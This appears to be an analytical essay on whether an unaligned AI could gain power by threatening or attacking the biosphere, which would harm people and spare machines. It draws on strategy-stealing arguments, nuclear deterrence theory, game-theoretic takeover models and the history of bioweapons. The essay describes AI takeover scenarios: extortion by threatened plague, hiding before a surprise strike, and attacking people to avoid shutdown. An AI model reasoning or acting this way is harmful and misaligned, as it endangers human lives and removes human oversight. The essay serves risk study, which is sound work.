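# Asymmetric vulnerability: attacks on the biosphere that harm people and spare machines

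## What the argument says and where it comes from

Asymmetric vulnerability means that the same attack does great harm to one party and little to another. The usual example in writing about artificial intelligence is an engineered pandemic, which kills people but leaves servers undamaged. People need air, food, water and freedom from lethal infection, while an AI system needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and a person or machine to fit them. The AI system needs the living world only to the extent that those things depend on it.

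A government that released a plague would have to expect it to reach its own people, which is part of what deters governments from doing so. An unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and the public do not share, might have much less to fear. A biosphere-scale attack is a deliberate act that harms people worldwide through disease, the atmosphere, or the ecosystems and crops they depend on. By threatening such an attack or carrying one out, an unaligned AI might gain far more power than its share of the world's money, land and computers would suggest.

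### Disease, air and food

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts catastrophes by how they start, how they grow to global scale and how they reach everyone. It matches each stage with a layer of defence (prevention, response and resilience, respectively). Biosphere-scale attacks differ from one another mainly in the last two stages.

A contagious disease harms people directly, and it spreads without further effort by the attacker because each victim infects others. It can cross the world in weeks or months. But it needs contact between people, so those who isolate themselves in time may escape it.

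An attack on the atmosphere would harm everyone who breathes open air, and staying at home would give little protection because outside air gets into houses. Unbreathable air would kill at once, while a change that worsened the weather would harm people over seasons by making harvests fail.

Attacks on ecosystems and crops would be the slowest, and hunger would fall first on people who cannot buy or store food. The pace might resemble that of Europe's Great Famine, which began with bad weather and lasted from 1315 to 1320. *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival* estimates the population loss north of Italy and west of the Urals at 10 percent and describes unrest, war and migration following the hunger.

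Some writers doubt that ecological damage could cause human extinction. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that even the loss of 99% of species would be more like a farming disaster, because people would be watching and managing the few species that kept them alive. It adds that only a larger catastrophe, such as a war or a bioweapon, could cause such a loss. A deliberate attack would be a catastrophe of this kind, so the second point is less reassuring here than the point about management. But an attacker who wanted leverage could still find a famine useful, even if most people would survive it.

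### Christiano's 1 percent

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and clear statement of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay on a broader subject. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to.) He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. As a first approximation, he expects people to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

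He supports this with a symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's work on coalitions. He divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and the 99 groups together should hold 99%.

The argument depends on a condition that Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of people has an equally good one. "Stealing" comes from game theory and just means copying. He also wants the influence to be flexible, so that people can decide how to use it once they know what they want in the long run.

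His argument for the assumption starts from the claim that the long-run outcome depends, roughly, on how much weight different preferences carry and on which outcomes are possible. He thinks people can do little about what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but present decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. People are therefore left to compete over how much weight their preferences carry. Weight comes largely from resources, and ways of getting resources are easy to copy: if an unaligned AI makes money in some business, an aligned AI can enter the same business and pay the money into a different account. Some strategies, such as favouring partners who share one's values, work only for those with many allies. A majority can copy these from a minority, but not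 the reverse.

As an exception, Christiano mentions in passing that decisions can also matter by causing extinction. Extinction changes what is possible far more for people than for a machine that outlives them.

He writes that there is no clean argument for the assumption, but that it is plausible enough to use as a default while looking for ways it could fail. He lists eleven. He considers a failure of alignment the most important, because people who cannot build AI that works for them cannot use it to copy the other side's strategies.

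The 1% setting is therefore favorable to people, because it assumes they have mostly solved alignment and hold nearly everything. Rohin Shah, in a comment under the essay, found it a little unclear how the world would get there. If people failed at alignment and deployed the systems anyway, he would expect unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. He could imagine the 1% setting if alignment were mostly solved and somebody then built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice. The vulnerability argument is interesting because, if it is right, people could lose even from this position.

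Readers of the essay were less convinced than its author. The essay's page lets them estimate the probability that the assumption is good enough to act on. The 23 who did gave a median of 28%, and only four went above 50%. These respondents were volunteers on a specialist forum, and some will have been thinking of exceptions other than the one about disease and ecosystems.

### The "Human fragility" exception

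The fourth of the eleven exceptions is titled "Human fragility". Christiano argues that an AI aligned with people will want to keep them alive, both because they prefer being alive and because they may need to be alive, with time and room to think, to work out what they really want and tell their AI to do it. An AI that cares only about making paperclips (the field's stock example of a goal no person shares) has neither reason. It can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the natural ecosystems that people rely on. The same threats would not work against the paperclip AI, because it does not catch diseases or need food.

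The asymmetry depends on where each side's values are stored. A machine can store the goal "make paperclips" as information and copy it to any number of places. "Do what this person wants" is a simple goal only for a system that can consult that person. If the person is killed, the aligned AI loses both someone it was supposed to protect and the thing its goal refers to. Christiano calls this a big extra liability and regards it as the fundamental long-term problem. A plague could therefore harm an aligned AI without damaging any of its processors.

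He considers one extreme solution, which is to put some people into cold storage and revive them after the danger has passed. He thinks this is workable, but he expects most people would hate a world that made it necessary, and he adds that it almost certainly won't be necessary. His next exception is persuasion, where an opponent changes what the person an AI serves wants instead of killing that person. He says this might be the worse problem, because people would accept physical isolation from something frightening more readily than being cut off from conversation with each other. So he seems to think that people could defend themselves against a physical threat, with sacrifices they might be willing to make.

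Christiano adds in brackets that the asymmetry may run the other way, and much of the later disagreement depends on this caveat. Values embodied in machines rely on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or a smaller liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. He does not guess which. If an AI's power stations and chip factories still needed human staff, an attack on the biosphere would threaten the people who keep the AI running.

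His list has separate exceptions for threats to destroy the whole world and for agents who mind its destruction less. The human fragility exception depends on neither, since the paperclip AI can value its own survival highly and still make the threat.

### A stronger version

A comment under *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a later essay on the different ways researchers use Christiano's term, makes the same argument more bluntly. The commenter accepts that if the assumption held, each side would keep its starting share of resources, whether the split was 50–50 or 99–1. But he concludes that the assumption is more or less totally false. Unaligned AIs can cause wars, pandemics and food shortages, and can strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, all of which harms people and the AIs aligned with them, "but not so much vice-versa". He adds that people quarrel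 among themselves, follow laws and taboos that their opponent can ignore, and weaken their own AIs to make them safe. Christiano had considered much the same list of problems and concluded that the assumption was close enough to true.

The comment goes further than Christiano's 2019 version in two ways. The commenter describes an AI that does the harm, while Christiano's only threatened it, and he leaves out the caveat about infrastructure. He offers no evidence for either change, and some of his examples are stronger than others. A war destroys power lines and factories along with cities, so it is far from obvious that machines would survive one better than people. Losing the oxygen would harm people and spare machines about as completely as any attack could, but the commenter doesn't say whether anyone could cause it. Pandemics are the clearest example, because people already know that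 new diseases can spread worldwide and that computers do not catch them.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is similarly pessimistic, but for broader reasons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argues that in many scenarios powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust the good systems enough to let them do what defence requires. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would close the gap. If he is right, vulnerability to disease is one of several disadvantages defenders face, and removing it would not by itself put them on equal terms with attackers.

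### Terms from nuclear strategy

A threat against the biosphere raises a problem that strategists worked on throughout the Cold War, which is how to stop an opponent from doing something it is able to do. Their vocabulary applies here too. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Glenn Snyder (1961) tried to bring together in one theory defence, which reduces what an enemy can do, and deterrence, which influences what the enemy intends to do. Earlier writers had kept the two ideas apart.

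Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack, as he had in a 1959 monograph. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with a loss greater than its gain, while deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. He admitted that the two are not perfectly distinct, because an army that stops an invasion also hurts the invader.

Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets out a simple condition for success, which he takes from Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to work when the would-be attacker believes that

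p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of the attack. If retaliation is as likely as not, the cost and damage together need only exceed the benefit. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at one in five, they must exceed four times the benefit. Punishment usually combines a low p with a large R, Yamashita explains, because a defender will hesitate to use hugely destructive weapons against somebody who can reply in kind. Denial combines a high p with a smaller R, and the attacker can estimate that R more easily.

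The formula assumes that an attacker who meets retaliation gets none of the benefit. This suits denial better than punishment, because a punished attacker may well keep what it took. In that case p(C + R) must exceed B, so if p is one in five, C + R must be more than five times B.

NATO's experience in the Cold War shows how both kinds of deterrence can fall short. Soviet ground forces in Europe were much stronger than NATO's, so the alliance could not count on denial and relied on an American threat to punish an invasion with nuclear weapons. Then the Soviet Union acquired weapons that could reach the American mainland. This gave it a second strike, meaning that it could retaliate after being attacked. If the United States punished it for invading West Germany, it could destroy American cities in reply. Europeans began to doubt that any president would accept that exchange on their behalf.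 Robert Jervis, whom Yamashita quotes, wrote that the Soviet second strike would "deter our deterrent". In the formula, R was as large as before, but p had fallen.

Because both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, starting an all-out nuclear war looked suicidal. The threat of retaliation restrains both sides only if each has something comparable to lose.

### Where the views divide

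People disagree about what this means for a small holder, an unaligned AI or group of them with something like Christiano's 1% of the world's resources. Some think the asymmetry is real and large enough that a small holder could threaten the biosphere to take far more than its share. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more hopeful. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that early detection, stronger immunity and similar measures could protect people well enough that an attack would not be worth making. Others build on the caveat about infrastructure and argue that machines depend so heavily on human labour that an AI which ruined humanity would soon break down itself. Still others would rely on trade, agreements and enforcement to keep the peace, either because an AI stands to gain more from a stable order than from wrecking it, or because, as Christiano remarks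 near the end of his essay, a majority can stop a minority's bad behaviour instead of copying it.

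## How asymmetric vulnerability weakens mutual deterrence

A government has two reasons not to release a plague. It might reach the government's own people, and the victim or the victim's allies might strike back. These restraints are separate, though they are easy to confuse because a war between great powers would usually involve both. Self-harm depends only on what the weapon does to its user, while retaliation depends on whether the victim can still respond and knows whom to blame.

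Nuclear weapons also involve both retaliation and self-harm. Smoke from burning cities might cool the whole planet (a "nuclear winter") and ruin the attacker's harvests even if nobody fired back. *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Koblentz, 2015) describes a proposal by the risk researcher Seth Baum to remove the self-harm and keep the retaliation. Baum suggested that non-contagious biological weapons could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Koblentz found the legal and moral implications disturbing and also disputed the strategic logic. Still, the proposal shows that a planner can want one restraint without the other.

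An unaligned AI that attacked the biosphere might suffer little direct harm, and people could not retaliate in kind. They would need a different threat, such as cutting off electricity or destroying data centres, and they would have to carry it out while many of them were sick, hungry or dead.

Asymmetric vulnerability is a serious problem because shared danger can keep the peace between rivals who have no other reason to keep it. Self-interest is enough to restrain them, even if they aren't kind, honest or law-abiding. If one of them is no longer exposed to the danger, its self-interest no longer protects the other. An AI in that position might attack people out of caution, without hatred or recklessness, if they are the main thing that could switch it off. It could do so while still partly vulnerable, as long as it expected to gain more from attacking than from peace.

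### Stake and exposure

A small model shows how much exposure matters. It is an illustration with round numbers, and no published paper stands behind it.

Suppose a party holds a share s of the world's resources in peace. It can attack once. With probability p the attack succeeds and the party gets everything, less a fraction d that the attack destroys or makes useless to it. If the attack fails, the party is left with nothing. Attacking is then worth p(1 − d) on average and peace is worth s, so attack pays when

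p(1 − d) > s.

The chance of success has to exceed s/(1 − d). The table gives this threshold for three sizes of holder and three levels of damage.

| Share held in peace | Attack destroys 10% of the prize | Attack destroys 50% | Attack destroys 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | never pays |
| 50% | 56% | never pays | never pays |

The small holder with 1% needs better than a one-in-five chance of success to expect a gain from an attack that would destroy 95% of what it hoped to win. If the attack would destroy only 10%, a chance slightly above one in a hundred is enough. If it would destroy more than 99%, even certain victory would leave the holder with less than it had.

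A holder with half the world needs about a 56% chance of winning to justify an attack that does 10% damage, and it should never attack if the damage would be 95%. A Cold War superpower was in roughly this position, because it had a great deal to lose and no victory would have left much worth having.

Low exposure to an attack and a small stake in peace independently weaken restraint. A badly exposed party that holds 1% of the world can still find a 20% chance of winning everything worth taking. Even if damage from the attack cuts its expected payoff to 5% of the total, that is five times what it has. A barely exposed party that already owns half the world would turn down a bet that gave it even odds of winning everything or losing what it has. So asymmetric vulnerability alone doesn't make an attack attractive. An AI that is barely exposed is much harder to deter if it also has little to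 lose from the end of peace.

The model assumes risk neutrality, meaning that a party values a 1% chance of everything as much as a certain 1%. This may suit Christiano's paperclip-making AI, for which the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, but it suits an AI with modest aims much less well. If a party values resources by their square root, so each extra unit is worth less than the last, the small holder's threshold at 10% damage rises from 1.1% to about 10.5%. If it regards losing everything as infinitely bad, it never attacks unless success is certain. Nobody knows which of these attitudes to risk an unaligned AI would have.

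The model also allows only one move, whereas a real AI could wait. If it expected its share to grow peacefully from 1% to 10%, it should compare the attack with 10%, and its threshold at low damage would rise to 11%. If it expected people to delete it next year, peace would be worth almost nothing to it, and very poor odds would be enough to justify attacking. The model also leaves out any value the AI places on people. An AI that wanted people alive, or wanted to go on trading with them, would have to count their deaths as part of the damage d.

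Perhaps the least obvious assumption is that failure costs the attacker everything. That happens only if people survive, discover who did it and can punish the culprit. Suppose instead that nobody can trace a failed attack, so the attacker keeps its share s and carries on as before. The condition becomes

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s > s,

which simplifies to 1 − d > s. The chance of success has dropped out. A holder of 1% would gain on average from an untraceable attack that destroyed 95% of the prize, even with odds of one in a thousand. States already see the attraction of anonymity. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, conclude that the usefulness of biological weapons lies in the difficulty of tracing them and in the user's ability to deny responsibility.

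### When a first strike is worth its cost

A published formula gives a similar result for nuclear war. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is mainly about the race between two countries or companies to build AGI, but he works out the nuclear case for comparison. A state that waits keeps the status quo, which he sets at zero. A state that strikes pays a fixed cost I. With probability π it destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it suffers retaliation that costs it D. Striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, so it beats waiting only if the prize is larger than

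(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose a strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy (π = 0.5) and I = 1. If the attacker would lose 100 to retaliation, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify the strike. That threshold falls to 7 if the attacker would lose only 5, and to 2 if there would be no retaliation.

A more reliable first strike also weakens deterrence. With the damage from retaliation still at 100, raising the chance of disarming the enemy from 50% to 90% lowers the prize needed to justify an attack from 102 to about 12. This is why nuclear powers went to such lengths to protect their second-strike forces.

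Tan does not apply the nuclear formula to an AI attacking people, but the formula can be extended to that case. D would be small if the survivors had no way to hurt machines, and π would be large if the attack left them too weak or disorganised to respond. A biosphere-scale attack could therefore lower the threshold through both D and π, although how far depends on what the survivors could still do.

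Tan's main result is awkward for anyone who thinks shared danger always restrains rivals. In his AGI race, whoever deploys first (the leader) wins the prize V with probability π, which now stands for the chance that the AGI is aligned. If it is misaligned, the leader and the follower both suffer a catastrophe costing D. The follower gets a share S of the prize if things go well. Their payoffs are:

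- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the catastrophe. With the same round numbers and a winner who takes everything (S = 0), a player prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the gap between these figures the "suicide region".

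The danger can even encourage a player to deploy. If one side thinks its AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40%, it gains from deploying first because it believes this spares the world the riskier attempt. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium, and it grows with D. At D = 5, the side deploys if the prize is worth more than 1. At D = 100, the threshold is −18, so the side would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

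Shared danger restrains a party only if holding back lets it avoid the danger. Waiting preserves the peace in the nuclear standoff, but in Tan's race it leaves the rival to take the same gamble. His result depends on that assumption, and he contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race has started. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. So even if people and an AI were both vulnerable, they might still fight if each thought the other was about to start a ruinous war anyway.

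### Trust or strike first

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI whose reason to attack is that people might switch it off. In each period the AI earns a reward r as long as it is running. In each period there is also a chance q that people shut it down for good. The AI discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward one period away counts for γ times as much as the same reward now. If it never attacks, its expected reward is

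r/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

If it takes over at once, it pays a single cost C and is then safe forever, which is worth

−C + γr/(1 − γ).

Saklakov calls the second amount minus the first the confrontation incentive, Δ. If Δ is positive, the AI does better by fighting.

For a patient AI with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown in each period and a reward of 1 per period, peace is worth 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of fighting. The AI should therefore fight if C is below 48.75. For a less patient AI (γ = 0.9) with a 10% chance of shutdown in each period, the limit is only about 3.74.

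C covers the resources the AI spends on the takeover, any damage from the conflict and the disruption to its work, so asymmetric vulnerability enters the model through C. C would be large in a war that wrecked power stations and data centres, but it might be small in an epidemic that left them running, at least until something needed repair.

If the chance of shutdown is zero, Δ is negative even when takeover has no other downside, because the AI gives up one period's reward and gains no safety. The AI's only motive to attack here is to avoid being shut down, whereas in the stake-and-exposure model it attacks to get more resources. An unaligned AI could have either motive or both, and reassuring it that nobody will switch it off would address only the first.

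Saklakov then lets people respond. They choose whether to trust the AI or strike first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Both do well | Catastrophe for people; the AI takes over |
| People strike first | People lose the AI's benefits; the AI gets nothing | Both do badly |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Saklakov argues that if Δ is zero or more, trust and cooperation cannot be a stable equilibrium. People know the AI would lose nothing by attacking them if they trusted it, so they strike first. The AI expects a strike and fights, which makes conflict the only equilibrium. If Δ is negative, peace can be an equilibrium, because the AI would lose by breaking it and people would lose something useful by striking.

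But a negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace, because people may not know that it is negative. Saklakov gives the payoffs only in words, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose people get 10 from trusting a peaceful AI and −100 from trusting one that attacks, while striking first gets them 4 against a peaceful AI and −10 against a hostile one. Striking first is then the better choice if they think the chance of hostility is above about 6%. If a betrayal is ten times worse, at −1,000, the threshold falls to 0.6%. So the more a surprise attack could hurt people, the less suspicion it takes to make striking first look sensible, even against an AI that might have left them alone.

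The AI's calculations can then change too. Take the patient AI again, but suppose it would lose 50 by taking over. With a 1% chance of shutdown, Δ is about −1.25, so it prefers peace. If overseers who fear an attack raise the chance to 2%, the value of peace drops to about 33.6 and Δ rises to about +15.4, which gives the AI a reason to attack. Saklakov notes this feedback in passing, although his game holds Δ fixed.

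A large gap in the model is its assumption that takeover always succeeds. If takeover worked only half the time and failure meant permanent shutdown, the patient AI would value attacking at 49.5 − C, which is less than the 50.25 it gets from peace even if C were zero. Saklakov's conclusion that an unaligned AI will almost always want to remove the threat of shutdown therefore depends heavily on the AI being sure it can. He also treats humanity as a single player and assumes each side fully knows the other's incentives. Real people would disagree about whether to strike and would have to guess at the AI's incentives.

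Both models also leave out third parties. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines what happens when an agent that has found one potential enemy cannot rule out others it hasn't seen. It starts from the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. In one example, the neighbour is certain to attack in every later round. Over a short horizon, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking looks clearly better.

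Unseen parties complicate this, because they might punish an agent that strikes or help one that holds back. Dam shows that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the agent thinks the chance of such a party acting is at most about 44.5%. That limit falls to 3.9% across two hundred later steps. A longer outlook makes Saklakov's AI more willing to fight, but in Dam's model it makes the case for fighting less certain.

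Relying too heavily on this would be a mistake. Dam's limits cover every belief the agent might hold about the unseen parties, including very unfavourable ones. An AI with good evidence that any bystanders were weak or indifferent could still decide to attack. But an AI planning to ruin the biosphere would have to consider other AIs as well as people, and some of those AIs might side with the people. The same uncertainty applies to people thinking of striking first.

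### What kept states from using disease

The historical record only partly supports the idea that fear of infecting their own side was the main reason states held back from biological weapons. If it was, an attacker without that fear would be a new kind of danger.

States have shown limited interest in biological weapons. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes employed fewer than a hundred people and never produced an effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only known large-scale use. Historians and arms-control scholars disagree about why states showed so little interest.

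When Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, one reason he gave was that the weapons could harm the country that used them. His government described them as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and warned that they could start global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker rejected this explanation in *Biological warfare*, a 2000 review of Ed Regis's history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology. Large field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably, and none of the diseases in the American arsenal passed from person to person, so they could not have caused a global epidemic. Tucker thought Nixon more likely wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap rival to nuclear weapons, and perhaps to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War. Regis pointed out that a weapon is unlikely to rebound on an attacker who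 uses it from far away.

This is good evidence that fear of infection was not the only reason for the American decision. It is weaker evidence about contagious weapons, because the arsenal contained none and so doesn't show how a government would have felt about using them. Fear of self-harm may also have influenced which weapons the programme developed, but Tucker's review doesn't settle whether it did.

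Cross and Carus think poor military value explains the record best. Generals had little use for an unproven weapon, and states readily sign treaties against weapons they don't want. Regis similarly argued that disease is too slow and invisible to force an enemy to surrender. Tucker disagreed. He thought a silent threat could be just as demoralising, and cited Gulf War veterans who said the possibility of an Iraqi biological attack was one of the most stressful parts of their service.

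Bentley (2023), in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, argues that explaining why states avoid biological weapons by their limited usefulness, fear of retaliation or the risk of harming oneself leaves out how repulsive people find deliberate infection. She points to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, whose negotiators said they wanted to write the taboo into law. She also notes that the United States did not restart its programme after Moscow admitted in the early 1990s that it had run a huge secret one. Tucker also gave moral disgust a large role.

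Cross and Carus reply that the norm has been increasingly challenged in recent years without any rise in the number of programmes, which suggests that something else is holding states back. American restraint after the Soviet admission doesn't show that the norm was responsible, because a government that thought the weapons useless would have acted in the same way. The secrecy of nearly every programme is better evidence for a taboo, since governments clearly expected repercussions if others found out. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades, so a determined government could violate the taboo in secret.

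There is also some evidence that the threat of retaliation deters biological attacks. According to a separate article in War on the Rocks, almost all the countries that held biological weapons saw them as a way to deter others from using them, and most promised not to use them first. Japan, the exception, used them against an opponent that could not reply in kind. Deterrence theory would predict this, but it is only one case, and Japan may have had other reasons.

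The fear of infecting one's own side seems to be a secondary reason for the general lack of interest in biological weapons, but it matters more for attacks that could harm people worldwide. Even Cross and Carus, who give military value the most weight, say that a pandemic's uncontrollable effects would be a reason for any state not to cause one, and that such fears have long dissuaded countries from pursuing these weapons. They think a massive release of a lethal disease would be in nobody's interest, except possibly an apocalyptic group's. An AI might be another exception because it cannot fall ill.

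The other restraints may not carry over to machines either. Tucker traces the taboo to an innate human aversion to poison and disease, which an AI would share only if its training had produced something similar. Nobody can retaliate against an AI by infecting it with a disease. A weapon too slow to win a battle might still suit an attacker that isn't fighting one, or that only wants to make a threat.

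Practical difficulty is more likely to carry over to an AI. Cross and Carus stress that a militarily useful programme needs money, equipment, facilities and considerable experience. They cite researchers at Cambridge who regard the move from computer design to physical testing as a major obstacle. Even an AI with little or nothing to fear from the disease would need people or capable robots to overcome that obstacle.

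## How a small holder could turn a threat into influence

An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources could use its ability to do harm in at least three ways. It could demand more and threaten to attack if people refuse, attack without warning, or take gambles with everybody's future that more careful parties would turn down. All three conflict with the expectation that 1% of the resources brings 1% of the influence.

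### Why anyone expected proportional shares

That expectation rests on two theorems in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her games, each of n players picks an action and the rules divide a prize among them. The shares add up to 1, so nobody can enlarge the prize or destroy any of it. The rules treat everyone alike, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that no player knows.

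Taylor's first theorem is that in some of these games a majority can take almost everything. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000 and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, while each outsider has one chance in a thousand of guessing it. So a small coalition cannot guarantee itself a worthwhile share in every such game.

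Christiano's 99% comes from the second theorem. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact is. To prove it, Taylor splits the large coalition into k − 1 groups, each the size of the small coalition, and has each group independently follow the small coalition's policy. In Christiano's example, k = 100, so there are 99 such groups. The rules treat these groups and the small coalition alike, and the shares add up to 1, so each of the 100 can expect one hundredth of the prize, and the large coalition can expect 99%.

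The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and the others divide the money. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Two allies who choose different colours will beat the other three whatever those three do. The three lose least by splitting two and one, and together they then lose half a unit. After rescaling the payoffs to add up to 1, 60% of the players get 50% of the prize.

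Taylor's proof also requires the majority to know its opponent's policy. She adds that copying that policy is harder in practice than in the game, because the best way to gain resources depends on a party's starting position, and it isn't obvious how to adapt another party's plan to one's own. She is less worried about spying because her strategy needs secrecy only within each small group, even though a small coalition may find it easy to infiltrate a large one.

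If players can destroy the prize, the proof fails at its last step, because all 100 groups still expect equal shares but those shares may no longer add up to 1. Suppose the small holder's plan enriches it but has a 1% chance of ruining the world. If the other 99 groups copy the plan and each independently runs the same risk, the world has only about a 37% chance of surviving, so the majority keeps up with the small holder but loses most of the prize's expected value.

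An attack that harms only people also breaks the symmetry between players. Christiano pointed out that some strategies gain an advantage without gaining resources, such as manoeuvres in a parliament with obscure rules. He answered that groups can keep the option of setting up a different parliament. People have no such option with the biosphere, at least until they can live without it.

How much these failures matter depends partly on what the assumption is for. Christiano said in the comments that he meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated the essay with him there at length, thought it made more sense as a goal to work towards, which would make the exceptions problems to solve. But Dai also doubts that the long-run future is close to unit-sum even without threats. In one of his examples, two players each own half a galaxy and compete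 for a second one by burning what they own. In equilibrium, each burns half of what it owns, they split the second galaxy evenly, and a quarter of the combined wealth is gone. Defenders of the assumption reply that a fast-moving settler may need only a tiny fraction of its resources to claim distant ones, and that the parties would probably negotiate. Even if both replies are right, a party that can credibly threaten ruin during the negotiation still has an advantage.

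### Extortion

Christiano's exception on bargaining describes a world of 99% X-agents and 1% Y-agents, with different values. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless the two sets of values get an even split. If the threat works, the Y-agents' share of influence rises from 1% to 50%.

The X-agents can't gain influence the same way, because they already have 99% and a threat could win them at most one more percentage point. Being 99 times as numerous doesn't help them either, because they all want the same thing, and 99 demands for X would gain no more than a single demand would.

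A standard theory of bargaining predicts an even split. John Nash proposed a solution for two players who can each choose a threat before they negotiate. Suppose they can transfer payoffs between them, and let T be the most they can have in total. Let G be what the first player would have minus what the second would have if talks failed and each carried out its best threat. The first player then gets (T + G)/2 and the second gets (T − G)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman extend this solution to games with many players, and one of their applications is the economic value of an official's authority to grant building permits. This is a good comparison because an official can profit from the power to block a building without contributing anything to it.

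The table applies Nash's formula to a holder of 1%. It assumes people have no effective counter-threat.

| What would be left if talks failed | Gap | AI's share after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| People 99, AI 1 (no usable threat) | 98 | 1% |
| People 89.1, AI 1 | 88.1 | about 6% |
| People 49.5, AI 1 | 48.5 | about 26% |
| People 0, AI 0 | 0 | 50% |
| People 0, AI 1 | −1 | 50.5% |

A threat to deprive people of a tenth of what they have would raise the AI's share sixfold. In the last two rows, an AI that would perish with its victims gets 50%, and one that would survive unharmed gets 50.5%. The difference is small because the AI has only 1% to lose. For the same reason, a counter-threat to destroy the AI's holdings would win back only half a point.

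In this theory, the AI's leverage comes almost entirely from the harm it can do to others. Asymmetric vulnerability matters mainly for whether people believe the threat, which the theory takes for granted because Nash's solution treats threats as binding. The solution also measures everything in units that both sides value equally, but people's lives don't convert easily into shares of the world's resources.

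In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman lists a threat of mutually assured destruction with bioweapons among the ways an AI might take over. The phrase "mutually assured" only partly fits, because the AI could survive the weapon. He also mentions cyberattacks, robot armies and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. The offers may matter as much as the threat, because a government that would never surrender to an extorter might accept a profitable deal from one, especially if it expected its neighbour to accept first.

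### A hidden first strike

An AI that attacks without warning doesn't need anyone to believe a threat. A commenter under Christiano's essay argues that this option undermines the 1% example from the start, because the small party can try to eliminate the large one and keep everything. The majority could easily destroy the AI with overwhelming force if people knew where it was. But an AI planning such an attack would hide first, and people can't strike an opponent they don't know exists. The commenter compares this to a duel between two equally fast gunmen, one of whom decides that the winning strategy is to shoot only after the other has fired.

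Another commenter replied that the assumption doesn't tell anyone to wait for an opponent's move and then imitate it. This is right by definition, but it doesn't help people much. In Taylor's theorem, the majority can choose its policy knowing its opponent's, which it can't do if the opponent is hidden. People would have to prepare for an attack without knowing who might launch it or whether anyone would.

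The commenter also claims, without giving a calculation, that a group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory because attack is much easier than defence. The claim is about what such a group could do with its resources, and the percentage adds little.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington whose participants included well-known AI researchers and former senior officials. In the scenario, an AI openly went out of control, and governments unplugged servers worldwide. That took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The participants largely agreed that it would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone and rebuild its power.

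The exercise is evidence only of what informed people find plausible. Nobody had to show how an AI with a few computers would reach a position of strength. The participants had also shut down every other AI that might have competed with it, and according to the article, the outcome is less clear if such systems are still running. Still, the exercise shows that shutting down the known machines may leave people facing a smaller opponent they can no longer find.

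### Recklessness

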